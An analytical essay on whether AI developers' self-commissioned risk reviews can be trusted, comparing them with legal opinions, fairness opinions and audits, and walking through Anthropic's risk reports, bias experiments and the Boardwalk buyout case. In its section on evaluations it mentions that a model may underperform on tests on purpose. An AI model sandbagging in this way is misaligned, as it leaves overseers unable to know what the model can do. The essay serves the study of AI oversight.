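# Can assurance that AI developers commission about their own models be trusted? The evidence from legal opinions, fairness opinions and financial audits

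## What does it mean for an AI developer to commission assurance about its own model?

Companies that build the most capable AI models write their own reports on how dangerous those models are, and some invite outsiders to review the reports. Accountants call this kind of review assurance, which means that someone examines a claim and states how far others may rely on it. Lawyers, investment bankers and accountants have long sold assurance to clients who choose them, pay them and usually need a favourable answer. An opinion is commissioned when the client who requests it has a stake in the answer, and these professions have a long record of how such opinions turn out.

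A developer that wants to release a model may write a report arguing that the risk is very low, then ask an outside group to review the argument. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did roughly this in February 2026. It argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, and it gave non-public material to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support that claim.

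Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, leaves much of this process in the company's hands. Internal experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. Anthropic picks the outside reviewers after consulting its board and with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that also appoints some of its directors. The policy requires outside review only when a model has crossed a threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report also leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusion for themselves. The Trust may request a review in other cases, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, as the commentator Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic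 Risk Report*. Anthropic calls outside review "an experiment", since no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

### Four roles

The accounting profession describes assurance as a relationship among three parties. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls them the responsible party, who runs the operation or supplies the information; the practitioner, who examines it; and the users, who want to know whether to trust it. ICAEW says either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, so hiring is a separate role. That makes four roles: the party making the claim, the client who selects and pays the assessor, the assessor, and the relying party, who acts on the opinion without having chosen who gives it.

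| | Author of the claim | Client | Assessor | Relying party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety case or risk report | The developer's staff | The developer | A reviewer whom the developer invites | Users, governments, the public |
| Legal opinion | The person or body that wants to act and says the act is lawful | The same person or body | The lawyer | Anyone who deals with the client on the strength of the opinion |
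| Fairness opinion | The directors who propose a deal at a given price | The board | An investment bank | Shareholders |
| Financial audit | Management, which prepares the accounts | The company | An accounting firm | Investors and creditors |

In every row, the client is on the same side as whoever makes the claim. This is the client-pays model, and assurance does not require it. The definition in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian professional standard, requires only that the work aim to raise the confidence of users "other than the responsible party".

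The rows differ in what the assessor owes to the people who rely on the work. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co* (1984), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court contrasted lawyers with auditors. A lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, with a duty to present the client's case in the most favourable light, while an auditor who certifies a public company's accounts owes allegiance to its creditors, its stockholders and the investing public, whoever pays for the audit. Fairness opinions fall somewhere between. The SEC (2007), the US securities regulator, described how boards routinely obtain these opinions when control of a company changes hands, with the bank addressing whether the price is fair from a financial point of view. The opinion helps to inform shareholders, but it also serves as a sign that the directors took care, so the client is buying some protection for itself.

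A reviewer of an AI risk report fits neither of the court's descriptions exactly. Anthropic lets its reviewers publish criticism, including criticism of its conduct during the review, as long as they don't disclose confidential information. That resembles the auditor's position, but the freedom comes from a company policy that Anthropic can amend. Developers also have the same defensive motive as corporate boards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence for use in court among the benefits that a developer gets from an audit.

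### What each kind of work can establish

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. From the start, the people who built and ran a plant were meant to write its safety case, because they were thought to know best how to meet the goals a regulator set.

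*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. It puts the burden of proof on the safety case's author, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In the paper's worked sketch, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills a thousand people below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and test results are the evidence. The scope ends once the model has improved by more than a set margin, and the developer then has to write a new case.

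A sound safety case supports only the conclusion that a system is safe enough in a particular setting and under particular assumptions. The method has been used for a long time, but its effect on safety is still uncertain. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works, though most practitioners think it does. Habli and colleagues favour the method but acknowledge that it can become a paper exercise. An official review highlighted this danger after a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in 2006. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that AI researchers' adaptations of the method have significant limitations.

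In nuclear power, the operator writes the safety case, but a regulator must approve it before granting a licence. Under Anthropic's policy, the company writes the argument, proposes the reviewer and makes the decision itself.

In a related document, called a risk report, a developer argues how much risk its models pose. The report does not have to show that the risk is below a set level. Anthropic's policy calls for an overall assessment of risk and then an explanation of whether the benefits justify it, so the company could report a high risk and go ahead without breaking its own rules. The reports come every three to six months and need not coincide with a release.

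Brundage and colleagues offer usable definitions of the remaining terms. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification determines whether one specific claim is true, such as the stated amount of computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party, who gathers evidence on whether an organisation's statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. In certification, a body with recognised authority then declares whether the standard has been met, usually as a yes or a no.

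An evaluation can show that a model did something on a given test. A failed test is weaker evidence that the model can't do it, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. An audit needs a standard to audit against and honest inputs. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance, of which only the highest can rule out material deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the first level. They also warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A certificate has all these weaknesses, but its one-word result doesn't show them.

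Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, separates generating facts from analyzing evidence, a distinction that cuts across these terms. Testing a model for dangerous abilities generates facts, while reviewing a developer's risk report means judging an argument that rests largely on facts the developer supplied. Buck thinks the two jobs call for different skills. He also asks whether a conclusion depends on facts that the assessor saw and the reader cannot see. If so, the reader has to trust the assessor, so it matters a good deal who chose the assessor.

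### Independence, and two ways to be wrong

Auditing rules use the word "independence" in two senses. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, adopted in 2000, treats independence in fact as an objective, unbiased state of mind. Because nobody can observe a state of mind, the rule also requires independence in appearance. An auditor fails this second test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The SEC kept both requirements when it revised the rule in 2020.

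Anthropic's conditions for reviewers mostly concern things an outsider could observe. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved must not be related to, romantically involved with or living with Anthropic staff. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. The policy's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, which does not rule out a team that depends on them heavily.

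There is also a trade-off between a reviewer's independence and its access to internal information. The Next Web's article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August 2026 report included a review written by Claude itself, after Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, chat channels and code. Few outsiders could expect that much access, but no informed investor would consider that reviewer independent.

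A favourable opinion can be wrong even when its author has no conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues give two separate reasons why developers' internal assessments fall short: the companies do not fully understand the risks of what they build, and their incentives discourage caution. Limited understanding produces honest error, while the incentives produce conflict-driven optimism, the part of an opinion's favourable lean that comes from its author's ties to the client. Honest error can also lean in one direction, for instance when everyone in a close-knit team shares an assumption, so a run of favourable reports does not by itself prove a conflict. Better tests and more expertise reduce honest error but do little about an assessor who fears losing the next contract.

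Developers' reports on their own models are not always reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, even though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". This suggests that Anthropic wanted more than reassurance from its assessment.

### Structural fixes

Regulators and reformers have tried or proposed seven kinds of structural fix. These change the assessor's situation rather than relying on professional ethics to make the assessor resist the client.

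Disclosure is the mildest safeguard. FINRA's rule *5150. Fairness Opinions* requires a US securities firm that expects shareholders to see its opinion to state there whether its pay depends on the deal going through. The client still chooses and pays the firm, and readers must decide how far to discount the opinion. Banning assessors from selling other services to the client goes further, because it removes a reason to keep the client happy. In 2000 the SEC barred auditors from providing certain services, including fairness opinions, to the companies they audit. Consulting and similar work had by then grown from 13% of the largest accounting firms' revenue in 1981 to about half. Rotation replaces the assessor, or its senior staff, after a fixed period, before long acquaintance with the client softens their judgement.

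Two other fixes add a check on the assessor. In public inspection, an official body examines how assessors work and can punish poor work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board that oversees US audit firms. In a back-check, which is narrower, a second person repeats part of the assessor's work to measure how accurate it was.

If an outside body chose and paid the reviewers, they would no longer depend on the developer for their appointment or fees. This should also stop opinion shopping, in which a client approaches several experts, or replaces one, until it gets a favourable opinion. Anthropic took a partial step in April 2026, when the Trust gained the power to approve the choice of reviewers, though the company still proposes the names, according to its policy change log (Anthropic, 2026).

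The last fix is to make somebody pay for a bad opinion, either through lawsuits by those who relied on it or through insurance. It now competes with a proposal for governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify AI developers against set outcomes. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick their own certifier recreates the old conflict of interest, and recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment.

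### Where the comparison with older professions breaks down

Financial accounts describe a period that has ended, and an auditor can compare them with bank statements, contracts and stock in a warehouse. A statement that a model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe is a forecast, and events may never test it. If a system runs for *n* years without a catastrophe, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 3/*n*. Confirming the one-in-ten-million target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would therefore take about thirty million years without a catastrophe. A developer whose models carried a 1% annual risk of catastrophe would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99 to the tenth power), and its assurances would look sound throughout that time.

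There are also few agreed standards for assessing models. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it now needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out a model having reached one of its capability thresholds.

Accounts contain forecasts too, so the contrast is easy to exaggerate. The papers at issue in the Arthur Young case, for example, concerned an auditor's estimates of tax that a company might later owe. A legal opinion predicts what a court would decide, and a fairness opinion judges what a company is worth. These opinions are probably the closer precedents for a risk report's conclusion, while auditing is the better guide to its factual parts, such as whether a safeguard exists or whether staff ran a test as described.

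Optimism caused by a conflict of interest can be measured without knowing the true risk. Suppose two equally skilled assessors have the same access to the same model, but the developer chose one and somebody else chose the other. The true risk and any errors in their shared methods affect both opinions equally, so they cancel when the opinions are compared. The average difference over many such pairs is the effect of being chosen by the developer.

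## How does being chosen and paid by the client change an expert's opinion?

Being chosen and paid by the client can bias an expert's opinion in five ways, even without bribery. The client can pick a lenient expert. The expert may hope for more work, or may drift towards the client's view without noticing. The client also tends to decide what the expert examines and on which assumptions, and it often sees a draft while the wording can still change. Each of these needs separate treatment, because fixing one can leave the others in place. For example, a flat fee removes the reward for a particular answer, but the client still chooses the expert.

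### Picking a lenient expert

Because clients choose their experts, the opinions that reach the public tend to favour the client, even if every expert is sincere and none changes their mind. Some experts are stricter than others, and a client who learns from earlier work or a preliminary conversation that an expert is strict can hire someone else.

Experts also sort themselves before any client approaches them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in a death penalty case. Most (68%) would work for either side or for the court, and 20% would refuse all such work. Another 9% would work for the defence, and in some cases the court, but not for the prosecution. This group, only 18 people, opposed the death penalty most strongly. Those who would accept any request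 supported the death penalty more than those who would refuse them all, so the experts available for hire already differed in their views from those who were not.

A worked example shows how much selection can cost the reader. Suppose that 80% of the AI models that developers put up for assessment are safe. An honest assessor passes 95% of the safe ones and, because tests are imperfect, 20% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 76 safe ones and 4 unsafe ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that a model is safe from 80% to 95%. In general, if an assessor passes a share *a* of safe models and a share *b* of unsafe ones, then

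P(safe | pass) = 0.8*a* / (0.8*a* + 0.2*b*).

If the developer asks three such assessors, who make their errors independently, and publishes only a favourable answer, an unsafe model fails only if all three reject it. That happens 51% of the time (0.8 cubed), so the model passes 49% of the time. A developer who knows of a sufficiently lenient assessor can raise the odds of a pass further by asking that assessor alone.

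| How the developer gets its pass | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Probability that a passed model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest assessor | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| Any one of three honest assessors | over 99.9% | 49% | 89% |
| One lenient assessor | 99% | 60% | 87% |

The chance that a passed model is unsafe rises from 5% to 11% or 13%, although the reader sees the same pass in every case. If the reader could also see the hidden opinions, and knew that one honest assessor had passed the model and two had failed it, the probability that it was safe would be about 7%. A company that replaces its auditor in the hope of finding a more lenient one is also shopping for an opinion, but it tries one firm at a time.

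The example assumes that assessors' errors are independent. In practice, assessors who rely on the same tests will often make the same mistakes, which makes shopping less effective. If their mistakes were identical, asking three of them would gain the developer nothing. The example also shows that a rejection from the lenient assessor is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe. A model that the lenient assessor rejects has only a 9% chance of being safe, compared with 20% for one that the honest assessor rejects. Similarly, METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 report arguably deserves some extra weight because Anthropic had invited the review.

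### Reasoning towards the client's answer

To test whether working for a client changes an expert's judgement, researchers have to rule out the effect of clients choosing their experts, which they can do by assigning experts to clients at random. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) did this with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who believed they were doing paid consulting on a batch of sex-offender cases. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the set-up. The experts first trained on two standard risk scales. Some weeks later they met for 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who posed as a prosecutor to half of them and as defence counsel to the rest. The experts then scored the same case files.

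On the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits that requires a good deal of judgement, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the same offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When every prosecution expert was compared with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, which ordinary scoring error would produce less than 3% of the time. The effect size, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, ranged up to 0.85. On the Static-99R, a more mechanical scale, it was between 0.14 and 0.42 and could have been due to chance, according to Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*.

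No group in this experiment worked for a neutral party, so it measured the gap between the two sides but could not show which had moved further from the truth. Not every expert favored the side that hired them, as Murrie pointed out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. But 15 minutes with a lawyer is a weak influence compared with months of work for a client. Short also reports that Murrie's group had earlier compared opposing experts in 23 real trials in Texas and found an effect size of 1.03. Lawyers choose their experts in real trials, so the gap should be larger there if selection adds to influence, although the cases also differed from those in the experiment.

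Accountants also favor whoever hires them, though the measured effect is smaller. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms five short accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The participants had good reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

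A second experiment in the same paper tested whether people can set aside their client's view when they are paid to do so. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, to negotiate the sale of a company. After writing a report for their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation. The researchers told them to be impartial and paid them a bonus for coming close to a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of nearly $8 million. When asked how far their role had moved their valuations, sellers' agents said $0.89 million and buyers' agents said $0.13 million, which together explain about $1 million of the gap.

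Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process moral seduction and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. The 2010 paper suggests how this might work. An auditor wins a client by arguing that the audit firm can help the client succeed. When the auditor later has to judge whether the client is likely to stay in business, those hopeful arguments come to mind first. Concluding that the client may fail would also mean admitting that the pitch was wrong, which is uncomfortable, and people tend to avoid such discomfort by changing what they believe. On this account, a sincere promise to be objective does little good, because the expert already feels objective.

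Later studies mostly support the effect but are small. McAuliff and Arter (2016), whose work Short summarises, had 25 expert witnesses read a police interview with a child who might have been a victim. Experts on the prosecution's side made a larger share of their comments in its favour (an effect size of 0.84), and the side they were on mattered most when the interview was not obviously flawed. Short found the effect again among 82 participants, then tested whether reminding people of an expert witness's duty to the court would reduce it. The reminder made no difference, though with 38 participants the test could have detected only a large benefit.

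Vague criteria seem to give experts more room to favour the client. This is a concern for AI assessment, where Anthropic has said that it must rely on more subjective judgements than it would like.

### Hoping for the next job

An expert who depends on repeat work starts to decide close calls in the client's favor without being asked, because the expert knows the client will read the opinion before deciding whether to come back. Unlike moral seduction, this can be a fully conscious calculation.

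The company-sale experiment included a version of this pressure. Some agents received a fixed fee and others a share of their client's gains. A third group received a small payment plus whatever "future business" the client chose to award them afterwards, worth up to $10. Agents in this third group approved the client's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time in the other two groups, but two thirds of the changes they proposed moved the valuation further in the client's favour.

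How agents were paid made no detectable difference to their private valuations, and even those on a fixed fee favoured their clients. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a partisan shaped the agents' beliefs more than money did. That may be right, but each combination of role and payment had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment. In a third experiment, all agents received a fixed fee and some never met their clients. The agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million in their valuations, compared with $3.5 million for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. If the pattern holds, paying an AI reviewer from a neutral fund would help less than hoped as long as the developer still picked the reviewer and worked closely with them.

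Many economists would reply that experts have reputations to protect, since an assessor who passes bad work will eventually be exposed and clients have little reason to buy an opinion that nobody believes. Deck and Tracy tested this idea in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* with 72 volunteers, half acting as experts and half as investors. The experts estimated the value of the coins in two jars, and each investor then chose one jar. An expert earned 75 cents whenever an investor picked them as an adviser, and another 50 cents if that investor then chose a particular jar. Investors rated their experts from one to five stars, and later investors saw the average ratings. As long as investors did not know about the 50 cents, the experts' estimates showed no systematic bias.

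This is good evidence that reputation can work, but the people who relied on the advice in this experiment also chose the adviser. When the client chooses and pays, an assessor known for strictness can lose work. However, a developer that wants to persuade a sceptical public gains little from a reviewer known to be soft. How much that helps depends on whether the public can tell which reviewers are soft. The investors in Deck and Tracy's experiment learned what their jar was worth after every round, whereas a poor assurance about catastrophic risk could look sound for decades. A direct test of the client's influence would change who hires the assessor, as economists did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

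### Setting the question and haggling over the answer

An expert can reason correctly and still mislead readers if the client has framed the question. The client decides what the expert examines and supplies the facts and assumptions. The expert then reasons correctly from that starting point to a conclusion that a different starting point would not have supported. Readers remember the conclusion and may never look at the conditions attached to it.

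Much of an expert's bias towards the client can come from technical choices. To turn a Static-99R score into a rate of reoffending, an evaluator has to pick a group of past offenders for comparison, and some groups reoffended more than others. Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators about such choices, as summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred to report scores in ways that conveyed the lowest possible risk. A survey can't show whether working for the defence shaped these habits or defence lawyers sought out people who already had them.

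The instructions that a client sends may matter too, but the evidence is weak. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students the same ambiguous file on an alleged case of child abuse. Each participant first read a letter from the defence, from the alleged victim's lawyer or from the court. The two parties' letters argued their own side, while the court's letter set out both. The participants' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's account than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. A structured method for comparing rival explanations, which half the participants used, did not reduce this difference. Those working for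 the defence also found the case easier than those working for the court did, perhaps because their letter gave only one side.

Otzipka and Volbert report that Sauerland and colleagues were able to bias people with letters from opposing parties, but Arbiyah and colleagues, using the same letters, were not. A letter alone is probably too weak to bias people reliably.

Negotiation over a draft can bias an expert's opinion toward the client even if every change is an improvement. If a draft has ten mistakes, five in the client's favour and five against, the client may point out only the five that hurt it. The expert corrects those five, and the published version is more accurate than the draft but also more favourable to the client.

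There is little direct experimental evidence on this route, but people's estimates tend to move towards a figure they have just seen. Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest cites a study in which estate agents' appraisals of a house shifted with its listed price. Auditors can be influenced in a similar way because they usually judge the accounting that the client proposes and seldom produce their own valuation. One possible remedy is to have the assessor reach a view before seeing the client's. When Moore and colleagues had half of their auditors give their own answer before judging the company's, the order made no difference, though no client was there to argue back.

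### Disclosing the conflict

Regulators like disclosure because it is cheap, but it relies on readers to discount the opinion by the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave readers worse off. Their experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, assigned 147 students to advise on or estimate the value of the coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely. Estimators saw it from about three feet away for ten seconds, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more for accurate estimates. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while the others earned more when it was high. For some of the advisers paid for high estimates, this incentive was disclosed in bold type beneath the suggestion.

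The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who were paid more when estimates were accurate suggested $16.48. Those who were paid more when estimates were high suggested $20.16 when the conflict was secret and $24.16 when it was disclosed. The advisers also recorded their own best guesses, with a reward for accuracy. Those with a conflict knowingly exaggerated, suggesting $3.32 more than their own guesses when the conflict was secret and over $7 more when it was disclosed. Estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the advice by up to $2.50 more than those who were not told, but disclosure had raised the advice by $4, so they made larger errors and earned less money.

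The paper offers two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect readers to discount their advice. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been fairly warned, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further studies and again found that disclosure can backfire.

Not every experiment has found that disclosure makes advice worse. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that advisers deceived equally often with and without disclosure. The advisers did not expect readers to react strongly to a warning, nor did they consider deception more acceptable after one, which counts against both explanations. Some experiments have found that disclosure improves advice when advisers can build a reputation or readers can punish them.

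Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. The advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so an answer outside it was plainly a lie. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but Deck and Tracy's experiment supports him. An expert who misstates the value of a jar of coins can claim an honest mistake. The experts' estimates became biased once investors learned of the 50 cents, despite the star ratings.

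Disclosure may therefore improve the factual parts of an AI risk report more than its conclusion. A reviewer risks being caught if they wrongly confirm that staff ran a certain test, but if they agree too readily that the risk is "very low", they can always call it a judgement.

*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated and extended the coin-jar work and found that disclosure can help when advisers know little more than the people they advise, but can do harm when they know much more. Most readers of an AI risk report know much less than the experts who wrote it. Disclosure improved people's decisions when an unbiased adviser was also available, and access to such an adviser mattered more than anything else Robertson tested. But people were poor judges of when they needed one, so leaving readers to find a second opinion themselves may not be enough.

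## What happened when a legal opinion was the condition for a profitable act?

An opinion letter is a signed letter in which a law firm states its conclusion on a legal question. Many are routine. For example, a bank about to make a loan may want the borrower's lawyers to confirm that the borrower legally exists and that the contract binds it. But some contracts and tax rules let a client do something profitable only if a lawyer first gives a particular opinion, and the client chooses the lawyer.

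In a loan, the legal opinion is addressed to the bank, which can refuse an opinion from a firm it doesn't trust and can usually sue over a careless one. The opinions that did the most harm mostly went to the client. Those who stood to lose from them, such as investors or the tax authorities, had no say in who wrote them.

Tax lawyers grade their confidence in a conclusion. "Will" means almost no doubt, "should" usually means at least a 70 or 75% chance that a court would agree, and "more likely than not" means anything above 50%. These grades hold only if the opinion's assumptions are true. If a firm gives a "should" opinion at 75%, but it rests on an assumption that has a 60% chance of being true, the client's chance of winning is only 45% (0.75 × 0.6), plus any chance that the assumption is false and the client wins anyway. Lawyers have to assume some things, such as that signatures are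 genuine, but by custom they should not assume something they know to be false or the point they have to decide.

### The Boardwalk buyout

In 2005 Loews Corporation, an American conglomerate, put three natural gas pipelines into a partnership called Boardwalk and sold part of it to the public. A partnership was attractive because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which sets the maximum rates pipelines may charge, had begun to let partnerships count their investors' income tax as a cost. Loews kept control through the general partner, the entity that runs a partnership.

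In case FERC changed its mind, the partnership agreement gave the general partner a right to buy out the public investors. To use it, the general partner needed a lawyer's opinion that Boardwalk's tax status had a material adverse effect on its maximum rates, or was reasonably likely to have one. The opinion also had to be "acceptable to the general partner". Michael Rosenwasser, a leading lawyer for partnerships of this kind, headed the team that drafted the clause. He later testified that it was not supposed to be easy to trigger, according to *Memorandum Opinion Addressing Issues on Remand* (2024) by Vice Chancellor Laster, the Delaware judge who tried the case.

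On 15 March 2018 FERC proposed to end the tax allowance for partnerships, but left open what pipelines should do with money they had collected from customers for taxes not yet due. By Laster's count, four things had to happen before the proposal could materially harm Boardwalk's rates. FERC had to adopt it unchanged and decide the deferred-tax question against the pipelines. Someone then had to bring a rate case, the proceeding in which FERC resets a pipeline's maximum rates, and Boardwalk had to lose it by a material amount. Even if each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would have been 41% (0.8 to the fourth power). An outside rate expert thought a case against two of the three pipelines too unlikely to be worth mentioning.

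Boardwalk's managers concluded that their rates were in little danger and drafted a press release saying so. Loews, by then considering a buyout, changed the release to refer to revenues instead of rates. Marc Alpert, Loews's general counsel, then asked Rosenwasser, who had moved to the law firm Baker Botts, whether the release would hinder an opinion. Baker Botts answered that it would not, because it did not mention rates.

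Alpert also asked whether FERC's proposal was final enough to support an opinion. Greg Wagner, the Baker Botts partner who specialised in FERC, replied in a detailed email that the proposal was not final and would not affect Boardwalk's rates. Four minutes later Alpert asked for a call, on which Rosenwasser told him "we're already there".

Rosenwasser reached this conclusion with a syllogism. FERC bases maximum rates on a pipeline's costs, and those costs include the tax allowance, so removing the allowance lowers the rates. Wagner also wrote in notes of the conversation that there would be no examination of what FERC or the pipelines' customers might do. The argument left out the rate case, without which rates do not change, and the deferred taxes, which could have raised rates. It also adjusted rates for a change in a single cost, which FERC's rules forbid.

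A Boardwalk executive had found little risk in his first analysis. He then produced new numbers that, he wrote, "should get us where we need to go". The numbers compared each pipeline's costs with and without the tax allowance. Baker Botts's own rate expert said that this was not a calculation of rates.

The lawyers then had to decide how large a fall in rates was material. Rosenwasser asked Richards Layton, a Delaware firm, and described estimated falls in cost of about 12 to 16% as falls in revenue. Richards Layton said orally that a lasting 12% cut was probably material, but it would not let Baker Botts cite the advice. When Baker Botts corrected the description, one of its partners noted that there was no actual change yet and added "screw min", which Laster read as a reference to the minority investors. The final letter treated a fall of more than 10% as material, a lower threshold than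 the 12% Richards Layton had discussed. Lawyers at a third firm, Skadden, thought even 11% was probably not enough.

Boardwalk told FERC in April that it could not correctly assess the effect on its costs until FERC settled the deferred-tax question. Rosenwasser underlined and double-starred that passage on his copy. Baker Botts nevertheless delivered its opinion on 29 June, citing no cases or statutes and assuming that FERC would not amend its policy. The buyout closed on 18 July at $12.06 a unit, or about $1.5 billion. Justice Traynor recounts in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2025) that hours later FERC let pipelines keep the deferred taxes, which left the policy with no ascertainable effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates. Had the buyout been delayed by a day, FERC's decision would have settled the question and removed the reason for the buyout.

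### Five rulings

After a four-day trial, Laster ruled for the investors in November 2021. He found that Baker Botts had contrived its opinion to reach the result Loews wanted, and he awarded about $690 million plus interest.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in December 2022 without deciding whether the opinion was honest. The partnership agreement shielded the general partner from damages unless it had acted in bad faith, and conclusively presumed good faith whenever the general partner relied on an expert adviser. The general partner had relied on Skadden's advice that the opinion was acceptable, so it owed nothing. One legal commentary on Loews's victory was titled *Resounding Reversal of Chancery Court Ruling in Boardwalk Pipeline Partners* (2023).

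The investors' other claims went back to Laster, who dismissed them in September 2024 because he read the Supreme Court's 2022 decision as holding that there had been no breach of contract. But he stood by his findings about the legal opinion, and said the investors would win if the 2022 decision were read differently.

In December 2025 the Supreme Court decided, by three votes to two, that Laster had misread it. An honest opinion was a separate condition of the buyout, and the evidence supported his finding that Baker Botts had not given one. The general partner had therefore broken the agreement, but it owed no damages. The court told Laster to decide whether Loews was liable for interfering with the contract. In January 2026 it also sent back a claim that the buyout had unjustly enriched Loews (*Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, 2026). Both claims were still open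 when Loews Corporation (2026) published its results in February.

Loews maintains that it did nothing wrong. In a statement after the December ruling (Loews Corporation, 2025), its chief executive, Ben Tisch, called the process appropriate and said the company was "deeply frustrated" that a case already more than seven years old would continue. If Loews loses, it will owe interest from the date of the buyout.

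The two dissenting justices thought the trial judge should have asked only whether the lawyers sincerely believed what they wrote. In their view, he had instead decided for himself what the clause meant and treated Baker Botts's departures from his reading as signs of bad faith. They called the record "far from perfect" for Loews but did not think it showed bad faith. Honest error is hard to distinguish from optimism caused by a conflict of interest, even with the lawyers' private notes in evidence.

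Some of the evidence fits either account. Loews argued that the long debates inside Baker Botts showed care, while Laster took them as a sign of how hard it was to reach the answer Loews wanted. The dissenters' point has less force against the figures Rosenwasser misdescribed to Richards Layton, or the passage he starred, because neither depends on how one reads the clause. Laster also says he accepted the firm's interpretation of "maximum applicable rates" and faulted the firm for not following it through. Traynor accepted that the evidence could support more than one view, and said an appeal court should then leave the trial judge's choice alone.

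### Why a second opinion could not cure the first

Rosenwasser suggested bringing Skadden into the deal. He thought that if another firm advised the general partner that his opinion was acceptable, the general partner would be presumed under the agreement to have acted in good faith, and the 2022 ruling confirmed this. Boards sometimes buy a second fairness opinion for similar protection.

Skadden at first resisted giving the advice. Its policy was not to say whether something amounted to a material adverse effect, and it objected to some of the language in Baker Botts's draft. It agreed after Alpert threatened to fire it. "Really had to beat on them," Alpert wrote to his colleagues. He had planned to have Skadden defend any lawsuit over the buyout, but then decided to use someone else. The "future business" in the experiments described earlier was worth at most $10, whereas here a large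 law firm lost the work of defending a major lawsuit after raising objections.

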